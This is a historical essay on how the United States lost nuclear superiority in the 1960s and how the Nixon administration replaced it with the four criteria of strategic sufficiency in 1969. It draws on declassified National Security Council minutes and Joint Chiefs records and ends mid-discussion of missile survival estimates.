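# Nixon's doctrine of strategic sufficiency and the American acceptance of lost nuclear superiority

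## How the United States lost its nuclear superiority, 1962 to 1969

Strategic sufficiency was the standard by which Richard Nixon, US president from 1969 to 1974, judged American nuclear forces. Until then the United States had aimed for strategic superiority over the Soviet Union, meaning a lead in nuclear forces large enough to bring a better outcome in a war or leverage in a crisis. In 1969 Nixon stopped naming superiority as the goal. His administration listed what the forces had to be able to do, chiefly survive a surprise attack and retaliate, and considered them sufficient if they could do it, whether or not the Soviet Union had more missiles.

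The military chiefs wanted to keep superiority, while a number of scientists and senators thought the country could manage with much less than Nixon proposed. Much of the argument took place in secret meetings, but the government has since declassified many of the minutes, so historians can now check what each side claimed. A similar question arises today in artificial intelligence. The United States has declared that it wants an unchallenged lead over China and may have to decide what to do if it cannot keep one.

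### Weapons and terms

Strategic nuclear weapons are those that can reach the other superpower's homeland, and the United States and the Soviet Union each had three ways to deliver them. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land, usually in a buried concrete silo, and reaches a target thousands of miles away in about half an hour. It is accurate, but the enemy knows where it is. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) was less accurate in the 1960s, but neither navy could reliably find the other's submarines at sea. Bombers take hours to arrive, and a surprise attack would catch most of them on the ground. In early 1969 only about a quarter of American bombers were on alert.

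A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. An enemy who knows this has little reason to attack. Counterforce, the use of nuclear weapons against the other side's nuclear weapons instead of its cities, threatens that capability. A country has a first-strike capability if its counterforce attack could leave the victim hardly able to retaliate. In February 1971, Nixon told Congress that the United States kept all three kinds of nuclear force because each could do great damage in reply, and an enemy who learned how to destroy one would still face the other two.

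By the late 1960s two technologies threatened to upset this arrangement. One was the anti-ballistic missile system (ABM), which uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. Interceptors around missile silos help a country keep its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, while interceptors around cities weaken the other side's ability to do so. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, made this point to the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, on 19 February 1969. He argued that the Soviets would see a defence of American cities as the prelude to an offensive build-up, whereas a defence of missiles and bombers would not threaten them and need not even work perfectly. His remarks are recorded in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*.

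The other technology was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which puts several warheads on one missile and aims each at a separate target. The extra warheads can overwhelm an ABM system. They also reduce the number of missiles needed for a counterforce strike. An attacker with single-warhead missiles needs at least one for every silo, but a missile with three sufficiently accurate warheads can threaten three silos. The first American missile of this kind, the Minuteman III, went on alert in August 1970 with up to three warheads, according to Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*.

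### The count

In October 1962, when the Soviet Union's attempt to station missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to war, the United States had a far larger nuclear force. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* lists 1,600 American long-range missiles and bombers to the Soviet Union's 296, and more than 6,000 American warheads to about 300. The Cuban deployment would have doubled the Soviet missile force, but the United States would still have been far ahead and able to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation.

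The table tracks missile numbers from that point on. The 1965 row comes from the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft memorandum from Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson. The American numbers for 1969 come from the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), and the Soviet number comes from the CIA's *Strategic Offense*. The last row comes from Nixon's 1971 report to Congress, as reported in Time's *Nixon's World*.

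| | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US submarine missiles | Soviet submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 156 | 44 | 144 | 97 |
| Mid-1965 | 854 | 224 | 464 | 120–140 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,056 | 656 | – |
| End of 1970 | 1,054 | 1,440 | 656 | 350 |

By McNamara's account, the Soviet Union had some 45 missile submarines in 1965, but only 8 to 10 had nuclear power, and nearly all had to surface to fire missiles with a range of 300 miles. By the end of 1970 the Soviet Union was closing the gap at sea, and Nixon expected it to catch up within three years. The United States stayed well ahead in bombers, with 576 in 1969 against 185 for the Soviet Union, whose total included tankers.

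The United States still had more warheads than the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's published totals, collected by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, put the American lead at 4,500 to 1,000 in October 1967, 4,200 to 1,350 in September 1969 and 4,000 to 1,800 in December 1970. Norris and Cochran of the NRDC think these totals are too low for both countries. Even so, an official in 1969 could truthfully report both that the Soviet Union had drawn level in ICBMs and that the United States had three times as many warheads. The ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 4.5:1 to about 2.2:1 in three years, though MIRV was about to widen the American lead again.

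### Why McNamara stopped

The American numbers in the table stop growing because McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to early 1968, decided to stop adding missiles. The 1,054 ICBMs were 1,000 Minutemen and 54 of the older, heavier Titan IIs. The 656 submarine missiles were the full load of the Polaris fleet. The Air Force reached its thousandth Minuteman in April 1967 and then built no more silos.

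McNamara's reasoning began from a test he called assured destruction. After absorbing a Soviet first strike, the United States had to be able to kill about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (Poole, 2013), the Pentagon's official history of its senior officers, puts the population figure at about one quarter. In his 1965 memorandum, McNamara had told Johnson that nobody could, or needed to, state precisely how much destruction would deter. Whatever the level, the country had to meet it regardless of cost.

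Once the forces could pass that test, adding to them could serve only damage limitation, which means reducing American losses by destroying enemy weapons first or intercepting them. McNamara thought this was a poor investment against the Soviet Union. The Soviets had the money and technology to keep American deaths in the tens of millions whatever the United States built, and if they struck first, they could offset each American improvement for substantially less than it had cost. Since Soviet ICBMs, submarines and bombers could each inflict severe damage alone, even a very good defence against one of them had limited value. Each addition to a damage-limiting force also saved fewer lives than the one before.

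For the five fiscal years from 1967 to 1971, the armed services proposed strategic programmes costing $50.5 billion, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. The largest item he rejected was Nike-X, an ABM system for which the Army wanted $12.7 billion over those years. He later approved a light defence able to cope with a Chinese attack but not a Soviet one. He was willing to spend on better missiles. Newer Minutemen, some with MIRVs, would replace the old ones in the same silos, and he pressed on with Poseidon, a new missile for the Polaris submarines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and their chairman) disagreed with him about nearly all of this.

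His plans also rested on the memorandum's forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 to 800 ICBM launchers by mid-1970. McNamara saw no evidence in current deployments, or in Soviet economics and technology, for a higher number. The Soviet Union passed 800 well before then, and had 900 in 1968 according to the Nixon Foundation. The mistake was partly excusable. Soviet missile deployment had paused in 1962 and 1963 and then resumed with new designs, as the CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) noted. Estimating how large the new programme would become was harder, because for most of the decade American analysts did not agree on its purpose. Many of them tended to think Moscow wanted all-round supremacy, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, while the board that approved the estimates doubted that Soviet leaders could realistically hope for decisive superiority.

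Earlier in the decade, McNamara assured the National Security Council that the American nuclear advantage would not fall below two to one in the 1960s, though he added that a nuclear exchange would have no winner, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of the 520th Meeting of the National Security Council*. He was right by the Pentagon's count of warheads but badly wrong about land-based missiles.

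His cost argument held up better than his forecast. A Soviet Union willing to build a thousand silos was, if anything, more able to offset American additions than the one he had planned against. But American restraint did not lead the Soviet Union to limit its own forces. By the end of 1970, more than three years after the last Minuteman silo, it had added nearly 400 ICBM launchers to its 1969 count. Nixon was still unsure why in 1971. In the passage of his report reproduced as the University of Groningen's *The strategic balance*, he asked whether Moscow wanted only the ability to retaliate or forces that could destroy vital parts of the American deterrent, and wrote that the past year had given no definitive answer.

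### What Nixon heard in February 1969

Nixon had been vice president under Dwight Eisenhower until January 1961, when the American lead was still large. He regarded foreign policy as his own field and hoped to move from confrontation with Moscow to détente, a relaxation of tension. His closest foreign policy adviser was Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. Kissinger was a Harvard professor and refugee from Nazi Germany who had made his name criticising American reliance on threats of nuclear retaliation. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had served eight terms in Congress and knew its budget politics thoroughly. His deputy, Packard, had co-founded the electronics company Hewlett-Packard. General Earle Wheeler had been chairman of the Joint Chiefs since 1964 and had usually lost his arguments with McNamara's civilian analysts. William Rogers, the secretary of state, was a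 lawyer who had been Eisenhower's attorney general. Gerard Smith headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would soon lead the American side in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union.

On 21 January, his first full day in office, Nixon ordered National Security Study Memorandum 3, a review of the American military posture and the balance of power. Packard led the committee that carried it out. On 12 February, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, the military office that prepared the nuclear war plan, briefed the National Security Council. The briefers reported that the Soviet Union should come out "ahead or equal" in a nuclear exchange. They expected 58 to 87 percent of the Soviet population to survive, compared with 31 to 64 percent of the American population. According to Poole, their two main reasons were that Soviet warheads could deliver more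 explosive power and that Americans lived closer together.

With about 200 million Americans, those percentages meant between 72 and 138 million dead. Soviet deaths, out of some 240 million people, would have run from about 31 to 101 million. The ranges overlap, so in the best American case and the worst Soviet one, the United States would have kept a slightly larger share of its people. If 87 percent of Soviets survived, the upper figure, the United States would have killed 13 percent, well short of McNamara's fifth to a quarter. The number of dead depends heavily on who fires first and whether the weapons are aimed at cities or silos, so the 13 percent figure doesn't prove that American forces failed his test, but it helps explain how the briefing sounded to a new president.

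Nixon remarked that there had been an "astounding change" since the Cuban missile crisis. General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, explained that the United States had made no effort to keep ahead except in quality. American missiles were more accurate, so they could use smaller warheads, and the country was several years ahead in MIRV.

That lead was temporary, however, and when the council met again on 14 February it discussed what would happen when the lead ended. The Soviet Union was deploying a very large ICBM, the SS-9. If it were fitted with sufficiently accurate MIRVs of its own, it might destroy the 1,000 Minutemen in their silos. The CIA's planners were already using a figure of about 2,500 Soviet launchers by 1974. They assumed that the Soviet Union would keep adding 36 SS-9s and 150 of the smaller SS-11s a year. "We may have reached a balance of terror," Nixon said.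 He added that superiority had once given the United States freedom to act, but that this had changed.

The State Department Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the published records describes the arrival of rough parity as "surprising news" for Nixon. The missile counts can hardly have been the whole surprise, because the Pentagon had been printing comparisons of the two forces in its annual reports since 1967. Those reports did not include the government war planners' estimate that more Americans than Soviets might die in a nuclear war.

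At the meeting on 19 February, Kissinger introduced five possible postures for the American nuclear force, ranging from "dominance" to "minor deterrence", which was described in the minutes as fashionable at MIT and Harvard. According to the presentation, the United States had had a first-strike capability in 1962 but no longer did, and a five-to-one lead would be hard to recapture. Packard told the president that the Soviet Union would soon have more missiles in total, that the United States was ahead in submarine missiles and far ahead in bombers, and that neither side had dominance.

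## The case for keeping superiority: the Joint Chiefs and their allies

Wheeler heard Packard's assessment on 19 February and did not think the United States should settle for the position it described. He told the council that he would advocate an ABM system that gave the country a first-strike capability, "destabilizing or not", if one were technically and financially feasible. "Wouldn't bother me," he said, and Nixon replied, "Wouldn't bother me either."

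Nobody had such a weapon. Packard had just said that even a defence of American cities would not really give the United States a first strike, and Smith had warned that it would look like an attempt to get one. Nixon was thinking about allies. He had asked whether defended cities would make the threat of a first strike more credible when the Soviets were putting pressure on allies. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, and a president who expected tens of millions of Americans to die in return might not keep that promise. According to the Office of the Historian's minutes, just after agreeing with Wheeler, Nixon called the existing nuclear umbrella over NATO "a lot of crap".

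### What the Chiefs asked for

The Joint Chiefs set out their doctrine in the Joint Strategic Objectives Plan, which they revised each year to tell the secretary of defense what forces they needed. In the December 1968 edition, they asked for nuclear forces that could destroy or neutralise a comprehensive set of military targets, limit damage to the United States and its allies, and carry out selective attacks. The forces also had to maintain superiority and end a war with relative advantage, meaning with the United States better off than the Soviet Union. They had used almost the same words in the previous edition, *Military Strategy for FY 1970 through FY 1977*, so they did not devise this goal for the new president.

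The Chiefs also gave their reasons in that earlier edition. They wrote that deterrence is "a state of mind" and can fail if one side misjudges the other's strength or resolve, or if somebody acts irrationally. They considered strategic nuclear war the least likely kind of war, but thought that a smaller conflict could escalate into one and that Soviet leaders might strike first if they believed an American attack was imminent. Forces designed only to deter might then be of little use. Besides the destruction that McNamara's test measured, the Chiefs wanted to know how many Americans would survive, what weapons each side would have left, and how a president could end the fighting.

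The Chiefs wanted better missiles, but superiority in this sense did not require more of them. Their December 1968 proposal, which Poole prints, called for 1,039 ICBMs in mid-1975, slightly fewer than the 1,054 the country already had. By mid-1975, 560 of the ICBMs would be Minuteman IIIs with MIRVs, 25 submarines would carry Poseidon missiles, and twelve ABM sites would be operating. A new bomber and a new missile submarine, Trident, would follow by 1978.

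The chiefs disagreed about which weapons should come first. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chief of naval operations, wanted to keep a planned new ICBM in research and development until it was clear whether Trident would be enough on its own. General McConnell of the Air Force wanted to keep Trident in research and development. He argued that missiles stationed at sea, outside American territory, could provoke a confrontation when no vital American interest was at stake.

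### Four arguments for staying ahead

In June 1969, when the new administration was choosing a programme, the Chiefs told it that earlier years had been stable because the United States had "a decidedly superior force". Nixon had explained how this was supposed to work in *Remarks on the NBC Radio Network* (1968), a campaign speech from that March. He argued that during the Cuban missile crisis it was doubtful that the Soviet Union could destroy the United States with its smaller missile force, while American bombers and missiles were certain to destroy the Soviet Union. President John Kennedy's threat of retaliation was therefore fully credible, and the Soviet leaders withdrew their missiles. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) records that Wheeler appealed to the same crisis when the Chiefs met President Johnson that December. He said an American ABM system would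 help preserve the "favorable power environment" that had helped during the Cuban crisis.

Both men relied heavily on a single crisis, and historians still dispute why it ended as it did. The longer record of peace doesn't settle the matter either, because the United States had both nuclear superiority and a second-strike capability throughout these years. McNamara could explain the same peace by the certainty of retaliation alone.

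The second argument concerned Soviet motives. In April 1969 a Pentagon working group completed a study of nuclear strategies, and the Chiefs complained that it relied on a "mirror image" of Moscow, assuming that Soviet planners wanted deterrence and equality as American planners did. The Chiefs thought these were only the minimum Soviet objectives. They believed the Soviet Union was trying to improve its relative power, not simply responding to American actions. If so, an American decision to stop would not persuade the Soviets to stop as well.

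Events since 1967 gave them some support, because the United States had stopped building silos and the Soviet Union had not. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1968), a statement prepared for Johnson late that year, Wheeler reported no sign that the Soviets meant to level off at a particular capability. Their growth had "eroded our once clearly superior strategic position", he wrote. At the meeting in Texas he had expected 800 to 1,100 Soviet ICBMs by 1971, which was too low but closer than McNamara's forecast of the year before.

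A large build-up can have more than one motive, and the Chiefs were not always sure that Moscow was seeking superiority. Wheeler told Johnson in 1966 that nobody knew whether Moscow wanted parity or superiority. In late 1971 the Chiefs again found Soviet goals ambiguous, because Moscow seemed serious about arms control while it continued to arm. They had taken a more careful position in the plan for 1970 to 1977, where they wrote that the Soviet threat was serious enough to come first in American planning "regardless of the estimated intentions". This is a prudent rule for one country, but Soviet planners who applied it to American MIRVs and missile defences would have to keep building too.

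The Chiefs' third argument was economic. The Soviet Union was the poorer country, and the Chiefs thought economic pressure might force it to accept an inferior position. General Harold Johnson, then the Army chief of staff, had made a version of this argument in Texas, saying there were limits on how far the Soviets could respond to an American ABM system. McNamara answered that, according to an Air Force study and a national intelligence estimate, the Soviets would have to respond.

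McNamara explained why with an example. If the United States built a $10 billion ABM system, the Soviets did not respond, and the United States then struck first, about 70 million Soviet citizens would die but only 15 million Americans. McNamara said the Soviet Union could not accept this and would rebuild its forces until it could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand its own system, and after two decades each side would have spent $30 to $40 billion and be no better off. Wheeler, who had told the president that missile defence might save 30 to 50 million American lives, replied that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet reaction and that the Soviets would face grave uncertainty in aiming at defended targets.

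General McConnell unintentionally helped McNamara when he argued for a new ICBM by telling Johnson that $2.5 million spent on American offence could make the Soviets spend $80 million on defence. McNamara pointed out that this was his own argument against the ABM, that offence was cheaper than defence. By February 1970 the Chiefs were countering that, after the initial investment, it would cost the Soviet Union more to inflict heavy damage than it would cost the United States to maintain the defence. This comparison left out the initial investment, which Congress would have to approve first.

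While the Chiefs were making the economic argument, the Soviet Union showed no sign of giving up. Moorer, who had just succeeded Wheeler as chairman, told a White House budget meeting in July 1970 that the Soviets were building up their forces faster than ever before. At the same meeting, Kissinger warned of an American budget deficit of $20 to $26 billion and said that defence would have to be cut. Moorer replied that the country must not base its strategy only on what it could afford.

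Finally, the Chiefs argued that a country negotiating from relative strength in the coming arms talks could be flexible without endangering its basic aims. They also insisted that an agreement was not an end in itself and must at least preserve American security. The White House accepted part of this. In December 1969 Kissinger told Packard that Nixon wanted to move to the second phase of Safeguard, the administration's ABM system, "if only for bargaining effect". Laird, however, thought the larger programme the Chiefs wanted would put SALT at risk by making the Soviets doubt American motives. Moreover, two countries cannot both come out of the same war ahead of each other, so if the United States made relative advantage its goal in the talks, it would be asking the Soviet Union to agree to a disadvantage.

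### The fifth criterion

The Chiefs' quarrel with the new administration's studies had begun in January 1969, when Packard sent them a "pilot study" of five nuclear strategies by Systems Analysis, the Pentagon's office of civilian analysts. The strategies ranged from maintaining assured destruction to achieving superiority in offensive weapons with a major effort at damage limitation. In their reply of 14 March, the Chiefs complained that the analysts had nevertheless tied every proposed force to assured destruction and seemed to recognise no other criterion. They also thought the analysts gave too much weight to arms limitation and counted only deaths in their calculations.

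The Chiefs had a good point that counting only deaths ignores which side has weapons left. Two wars might kill the same numbers of people on each side, but one could leave the Soviet Union with 300 missiles and the United States with none, and the other could do the reverse. The survivors in Washington would face very different demands in each case. One strategy in the April study would have left the United States with a relative advantage even after a Soviet first strike, but the Chiefs still wanted the analysts to count industrial damage, the destruction of military forces and the military capabilities that survived.

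In May the National Security Council staff drafted a paper that defined strategic sufficiency by four conditions, and on 29 May an interagency review group went through it page by page. Lieutenant General F. T. Unger, the Joint Staff's director of plans and policy, suggested a fifth condition: "have the capability to ensure relatively favorable outcomes if deterrence fails". He argued that deaths and industrial destruction could not be the only measures of an outcome, because the forces each side had left were also crucial. The staff added his condition to the paper as the Joint Chiefs' position, alongside an objection from the office of the secretary of defense that it did not describe "a specific capability which can be achieved".

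The objection was fair, because Unger did not define a relatively favourable outcome, and it is hard to see what force could ensure one in a nuclear war. But the four conditions were not very specific either, and Nixon adopted them without setting percentages for the destruction of Soviet people or industry. The more important difference was that Unger wanted the United States to fare better than the Soviet Union, while one of the four conditions required only that it not suffer significantly more deaths and industrial damage.

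At a council meeting on 13 June, Wheeler recommended better offensive weapons, MIRVs or improved missile defences. He also argued that the president should base his decision on strategic objectives rather than a theoretical definition of sufficiency. On 24 June Nixon issued National Security Decision Memorandum 16, which contained the four criteria and left out the fifth. Poole attributes the omission to SALT. The criteria, as Kissinger noted, had to form the basis of the American position in the talks, and relative advantage was not a realistic objective there.

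The Chiefs lost the argument over weapons at about the same time. They had asked for forces that could meet threats considerably greater than the highest intelligence projections. Laird preferred minimum changes to the existing programme. This option met the four criteria and cost less, at a time when Congress and the public were turning against military spending. In the next budget, most of the Chiefs wanted full-scale development of the new bomber, the new ICBM and Trident. Laird approved early engineering work on the bomber, $6 million for the ICBM and design studies for Trident.

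The Chiefs proposed Unger's sentence twice more, word for word, then argued for relative advantage and for a "warfighting" capability, meaning forces that could both deter and fight a nuclear war. The table lists the exchanges as Poole recounts them.

| Date | What the Chiefs proposed | What the Pentagon's civilian leaders did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | Unger's fifth criterion, plus provisions for attacks that were less than all-out | Left the criterion out of the January 1970 guidance |
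| June 1970 | The fifth criterion again | Made no mention of relative advantage in the December 1970 guidance |
| After December 1970 | An obvious capability to emerge with relative advantage, and a credible commitment to defend NATO | Added the protection of allies against coercion in April 1971, but not relative advantage |
| May 1971 | "A clear warfighting capability" and relative advantage | Refused both in June, but endorsed war plans that included damage limitation |
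| After October 1971 | Warfighting capabilities among the criteria for sufficiency | Repeated the existing text in March 1972 |

The concession of June 1971 was small, because the Pentagon would buy no new forces for damage limitation. But the Chiefs had identified a real gap in the four criteria, which covered an all-out attack and a small or accidental one but nothing in between. They kept raising it in different ways for more than two years. In late 1971 they told Laird that the Soviet Union had a warfighting capability, and that deterrence could become "illusory" if the United States did not keep one.

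The Chiefs weakened their case by disagreeing about which forces the country needed, so even a secretary of defense inclined to give them superiority would first have had to choose among their proposals. In the plan they issued in January 1971, General William Westmoreland of the Army wanted sixteen ABM sites and his colleagues wanted twelve. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the new chief of naval operations, wanted to spend a growing share of the money on submarines and doubted that the country needed three kinds of nuclear force. General John Ryan of the Air Force wanted 250 more Minuteman IIIs and no decision yet on deploying Trident.

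On 22 May 1972 the Joint Chiefs circulated one more plan, in which they called warfighting capability "an essential part of deterrence". Four days later Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed agreements in Moscow that limited both countries' missile launchers and missile defences. From then on, Poole writes, American military planners concentrated on preserving equality.

### The campaign promise and the Senate

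The Chiefs had reason to expect better from Nixon, who had campaigned against the loss of superiority. But his promise in March 1968 was cautious. He said the United States must restore "at least a part of the strategic advantage that we once held". In the same speech he said that nuclear parity was approaching and that the Soviets had very nearly achieved strategic supremacy, so he already knew of the trend when the war planners briefed him in February 1969.

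The Republican Party was less guarded in its platform that summer. It accused the Democrats of making parity with the Soviet Union their controlling doctrine, declared that superiority had "proved its worth in the Cuban missile crisis", and pledged to restore the "pre-eminence of U.S. military strength". The pledges that followed covered submarine technology, military research, intelligence and Pentagon contracts, but not the size of the missile force. Voters could still take the platform as a promise of superiority, and The Harvard Crimson's *The New Missile Gap* (1968) described it as one. The student newspaper thought that this would impress Americans tired of the Vietnam War, and that Nixon's insistence on negotiating "from strength and never from weakness" seemed more prudent than the enthusiasm for arms talks shown by his Democratic opponent, Vice President Hubert Humphrey.

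Nixon went furthest on 24 October, twelve days before the election, in a radio speech that The American Presidency Project lists as "The Security Gap". He said the country had "a gravely serious security gap" and might be irretrievably behind by 1970 or 1971. Time (1968) checked his figures and found him "less than responsible". Nixon said the United States had a 50 percent lead in ICBMs when Eisenhower left office. By Time's count, the two sides had ten missiles and five at that point. He also said the Soviets were now 50 percent ahead in bombers, but that figure required including some 700 medium-range aircraft that could not return from the United States without refuelling in the air. He left out submarine missiles, in which the United States had an overwhelming lead.

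Humphrey answered the next day in a speech reproduced in the Democratic National Committee's *Vice President Humphrey Says Republicans Are Running Scared* (1968). "There is no security gap," he said, and he accused Nixon of urging "a mad escalation of the nuclear arms race". On 27 October a reporter asked Nixon about the charge on CBS News' *Face the Nation* (1968). Nixon replied that his information came from a Senate committee on military preparedness, whose Democratic members included John Stennis, Henry Jackson and Stuart Symington. The committee had reported in September that the Soviet Union had surpassed the United States in certain nuclear capabilities. Nixon acknowledged that it had also found the United States still ahead overall, and said he had pointed this out himself.

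A senator could sign that report without believing that the United States should try to restore its old lead. Jackson became the best-known Senate critic of the 1972 agreements, but in his amendment that year he sought equality in future treaties, not superiority. Richard Russell of Georgia, who was influential on both the Armed Services and Appropriations committees, was much closer to the Joint Chiefs' position. In Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes him as saying that if the human race had to start again with another Adam and Eve, he wanted them to be Americans, and on this continent rather than in Europe. Russell was applying the idea of relative advantage in its most extreme form, to a war with only two survivors.

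In December 1966 McNamara told Johnson that Senators Russell and Stennis would strongly favour an ABM system and could bring roughly 40 percent of Congress with them. The liberals, another 25 percent, would oppose it, and the remaining 35 percent were open to persuasion. Congress had already voted $165 million for the ABM, but when McNamara asked what the members had in mind, he found that they did not know and had only wanted to move towards an ABM system. Nixon would need support from Congress for any arms treaty. According to Krepon, the Soviet Union would not accept American superiority in the talks, and the sceptics in Washington would protest if the president stopped asking for it.

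## The case for sufficiency: how Nixon and Kissinger redefined the goal

Nixon adopted the word "sufficiency" to get round this problem months before he had a policy to go with it. He held his first press conference as president on 27 January 1969, a week after his inauguration. A reporter pointed out that Nixon and Laird had both stressed the need for superiority, and asked what that meant when each side could already destroy the other, and how it differed from what Kissinger called "sufficiency". Nixon (1969), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that sufficiency would meet his own guideline for superiority and, he thought, Laird's as well.

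Nixon argued against both "parity" and "superiority". Parity does not guarantee peace, he said, because wars usually occur when each side believes it has a chance to win. He said superiority puts the other side in an inferior position and so gives "great impetus to its own arms race".

The two reasons are in tension. If equal forces tempt both sides to fight, the obvious remedy is a clear American lead, but Nixon had just explained why the Soviet Union would work to erase one. His point about parity is also weaker for nuclear forces than for armies, because neither side can expect to win a nuclear war when both have a second-strike capability. Still, a president who accepts both reasons cannot set his goal by comparing the two arsenals, unless he chooses to be behind. Nixon instead based his goal on what the forces were for. He wanted enough military power to defend American interests and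 maintain American commitments, and he concluded that "sufficiency" was a better term than "superiority" or "parity".

At this stage there was no test for sufficiency. Nixon was due at the Pentagon that afternoon for his first major military briefing, and the National Security Council would not take up the subject until February. He had used the word in an off-the-cuff answer, though he said later in the same press conference that foreign policy should not be made that way. His officials spent the next five months working out what he had meant.

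### From five postures to four conditions

The review that produced the definition was already under way. In *National Security Study Memorandum 3*, Kissinger had asked on the president's behalf for a wide range of budgets and strategies for both conventional and nuclear forces. Packard's steering group, which included representatives of the secretary of state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the director of central intelligence and Kissinger, had until 1 July to report. Kissinger explained in his memoirs that the administration needed to plan and defend its military programmes "according to reasoned criteria" and to lead the public debate away from "emotionalism".

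The five postures the council considered on 19 February were dominance, improving the balance, maintaining the balance, stable deterrence and minor deterrence. Dominance meant recovering something like the first-strike capability of 1962, which might make American nuclear forces more useful to NATO. According to the Office of the Historian's minutes, Packard called this "damn near impossible" because the United States would have to destroy the Soviet force so completely that it could not strike back, and it had no means of destroying the submarines. He added that it would also need heavier and more accurate missiles, and that its bombers would arrive too late to help. He was less worried about money, since strategic forces took a modest part of the defence budget and spending 20 percent more on them "isn't that much".

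The presentation placed the existing American posture a little short of a significant edge. Maintaining the balance would make the forces demonstrably less useful for deterring attacks on allies. Stable deterrence meant a force deliberately designed to deter. Before the meeting ended, Nixon told his advisers to leave out minimum deterrence. Dominance was close to impossible, so the serious options had narrowed to a significant edge, maintaining the balance, and stable deterrence before Packard's group had finished its analysis.

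Kissinger had warned the council that no analysis could settle the question. He said that nobody could prove why an attack was not happening, and that for deterrence the other side's opinion of American forces mattered as much as the American one. Laird said the United States should think about its own security, not what the Soviets thought. Nixon disagreed and said it was important to "game plan it from their point of view". The next day, in the White House's *National Security Study Memorandum 24* (1969), he brought the deadline for the nuclear part of the review forward to 1 May. He also asked for an analysis of how Moscow saw the balance and how it might react to the American programmes it expected.

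In April the Pentagon working group reduced the choices to four strategies. The most ambitious would let the United States limit damage and come out with a relative advantage even if the Soviet Union struck first. A cheaper version would achieve this only if the United States struck first. Another provided only for assured destruction and protection against small attacks, and the last relied on arms control to limit forces, for instance through ceilings on offensive weapons. On 16 May Packard sent Kissinger a conclusion that weighed against the most ambitious strategy. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *National Security Study Memorandum 3* (1969), a major damage-limiting programme was not feasible given likely Soviet reactions.

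The National Security Council staff drew on all this for "U.S. Strategic Posture: Basic Issues", the paper that contained the four conditions. According to Poole, the staff were highly confident that the United States could maintain a credible posture against attacks on its own territory, whatever the Soviet Union built. They did not expect the United States to regain a position that others would see as markedly superior, because the Soviets were unlikely to give up gains they had worked so hard for. They also advised against unilateral cuts, which would almost certainly make allies doubt American resolve.

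The case for sufficiency rests on the judgement that the Soviet Union could prevent the United States from regaining a clear nuclear lead, but not from keeping the ability to retaliate. A government that made the lead its goal would therefore commit itself to something its rival could take away. The argument fails if the Soviet Union could not afford to keep up, as the Joint Chiefs hoped, or if a lead was worth having even for a few years.

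### The June meetings

The council met on 13 June to discuss the paper. Nixon emphasised that accepting parity or inferiority would put the United States in a "tough" diplomatic position during a crisis. Rogers said, "We need sufficiency, not parity." The choice of word mattered for a secretary of state, because by declaring parity the United States would be telling every ally that the Soviet Union had caught up, while "sufficiency" described only American forces.

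On 17 June, Kissinger sent Nixon briefing papers recommending that the National Security Council endorse the four criteria at its meeting the next day. He wrote that endorsement was important because it would "establish clear guidelines for the SALT talks and for consultations with our allies". A note to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* quotes his advice.

The discussion on 18 June showed why the negotiators needed a standard for what American forces had to be able to do. Each possible agreement would limit a different combination of weapons, and without such a standard the council could not easily tell which would help the United States. Packard reported that Soviet missiles had a two-to-one advantage in throw weight, the total load that a missile force can carry, so Rogers asked whether freezing the number of missiles would put the Americans at a disadvantage.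 A ban on MIRVs would slow the Soviet threat to the Minuteman silos but would also deny the United States its own extra warheads. Laird thought the effect would be about even. Nixon looked at the charts and asked whether a MIRV ban really was the worst option, as they seemed to show.

Nixon did not much like the criteria Kissinger offered him. They "add up to massive retaliation, don't they?" he said. "This isn't adequate." Massive retaliation was Eisenhower's policy of threatening a huge nuclear response to aggression, and Nixon had already told the council in February that it no longer gave the United States freedom to act. He asked for further study, but six days later he adopted all four criteria "pending further studies".

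The SALT timetable probably explains the haste. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, the council was due to discuss specific negotiating proposals on 25 June. Nixon's decision is dated 24 June. The United States adopted its new nuclear standard while the president still had doubts about it, partly because his negotiators could not go on without one.

### What each criterion required

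The decision took up one page, the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969). For planning purposes, and as far as nuclear attacks on the United States were concerned, sufficiency meant meeting four conditions:

1. The United States has "high confidence" that its second-strike capability can deter an all-out surprise attack on its strategic forces.
2. The Soviet Union has "no incentive to strike the United States first in a crisis".
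3. The Soviet Union cannot cause "significantly more deaths and industrial damage" in the United States than it would itself suffer.
4. The United States deploys defences that hold the damage from small attacks or accidental launches to a low level.

The retaliation criterion resembles McNamara's assured destruction without the percentages. American forces would fail it if so few weapons survived a surprise attack that Soviet leaders might accept the consequences. Because of the words "high confidence", they would also fail if American planners merely doubted that enough would survive. Planners could estimate the number of survivors. Smith told the Review Group in June that if both countries froze their forces at current levels, 79 percent of American land-based ICBMs would survive a first strike in 1978. He thought 44 percent would survive without any agreement. In a force of about 1,050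 missiles, those percentages amount to some 830 and 460 survivors.
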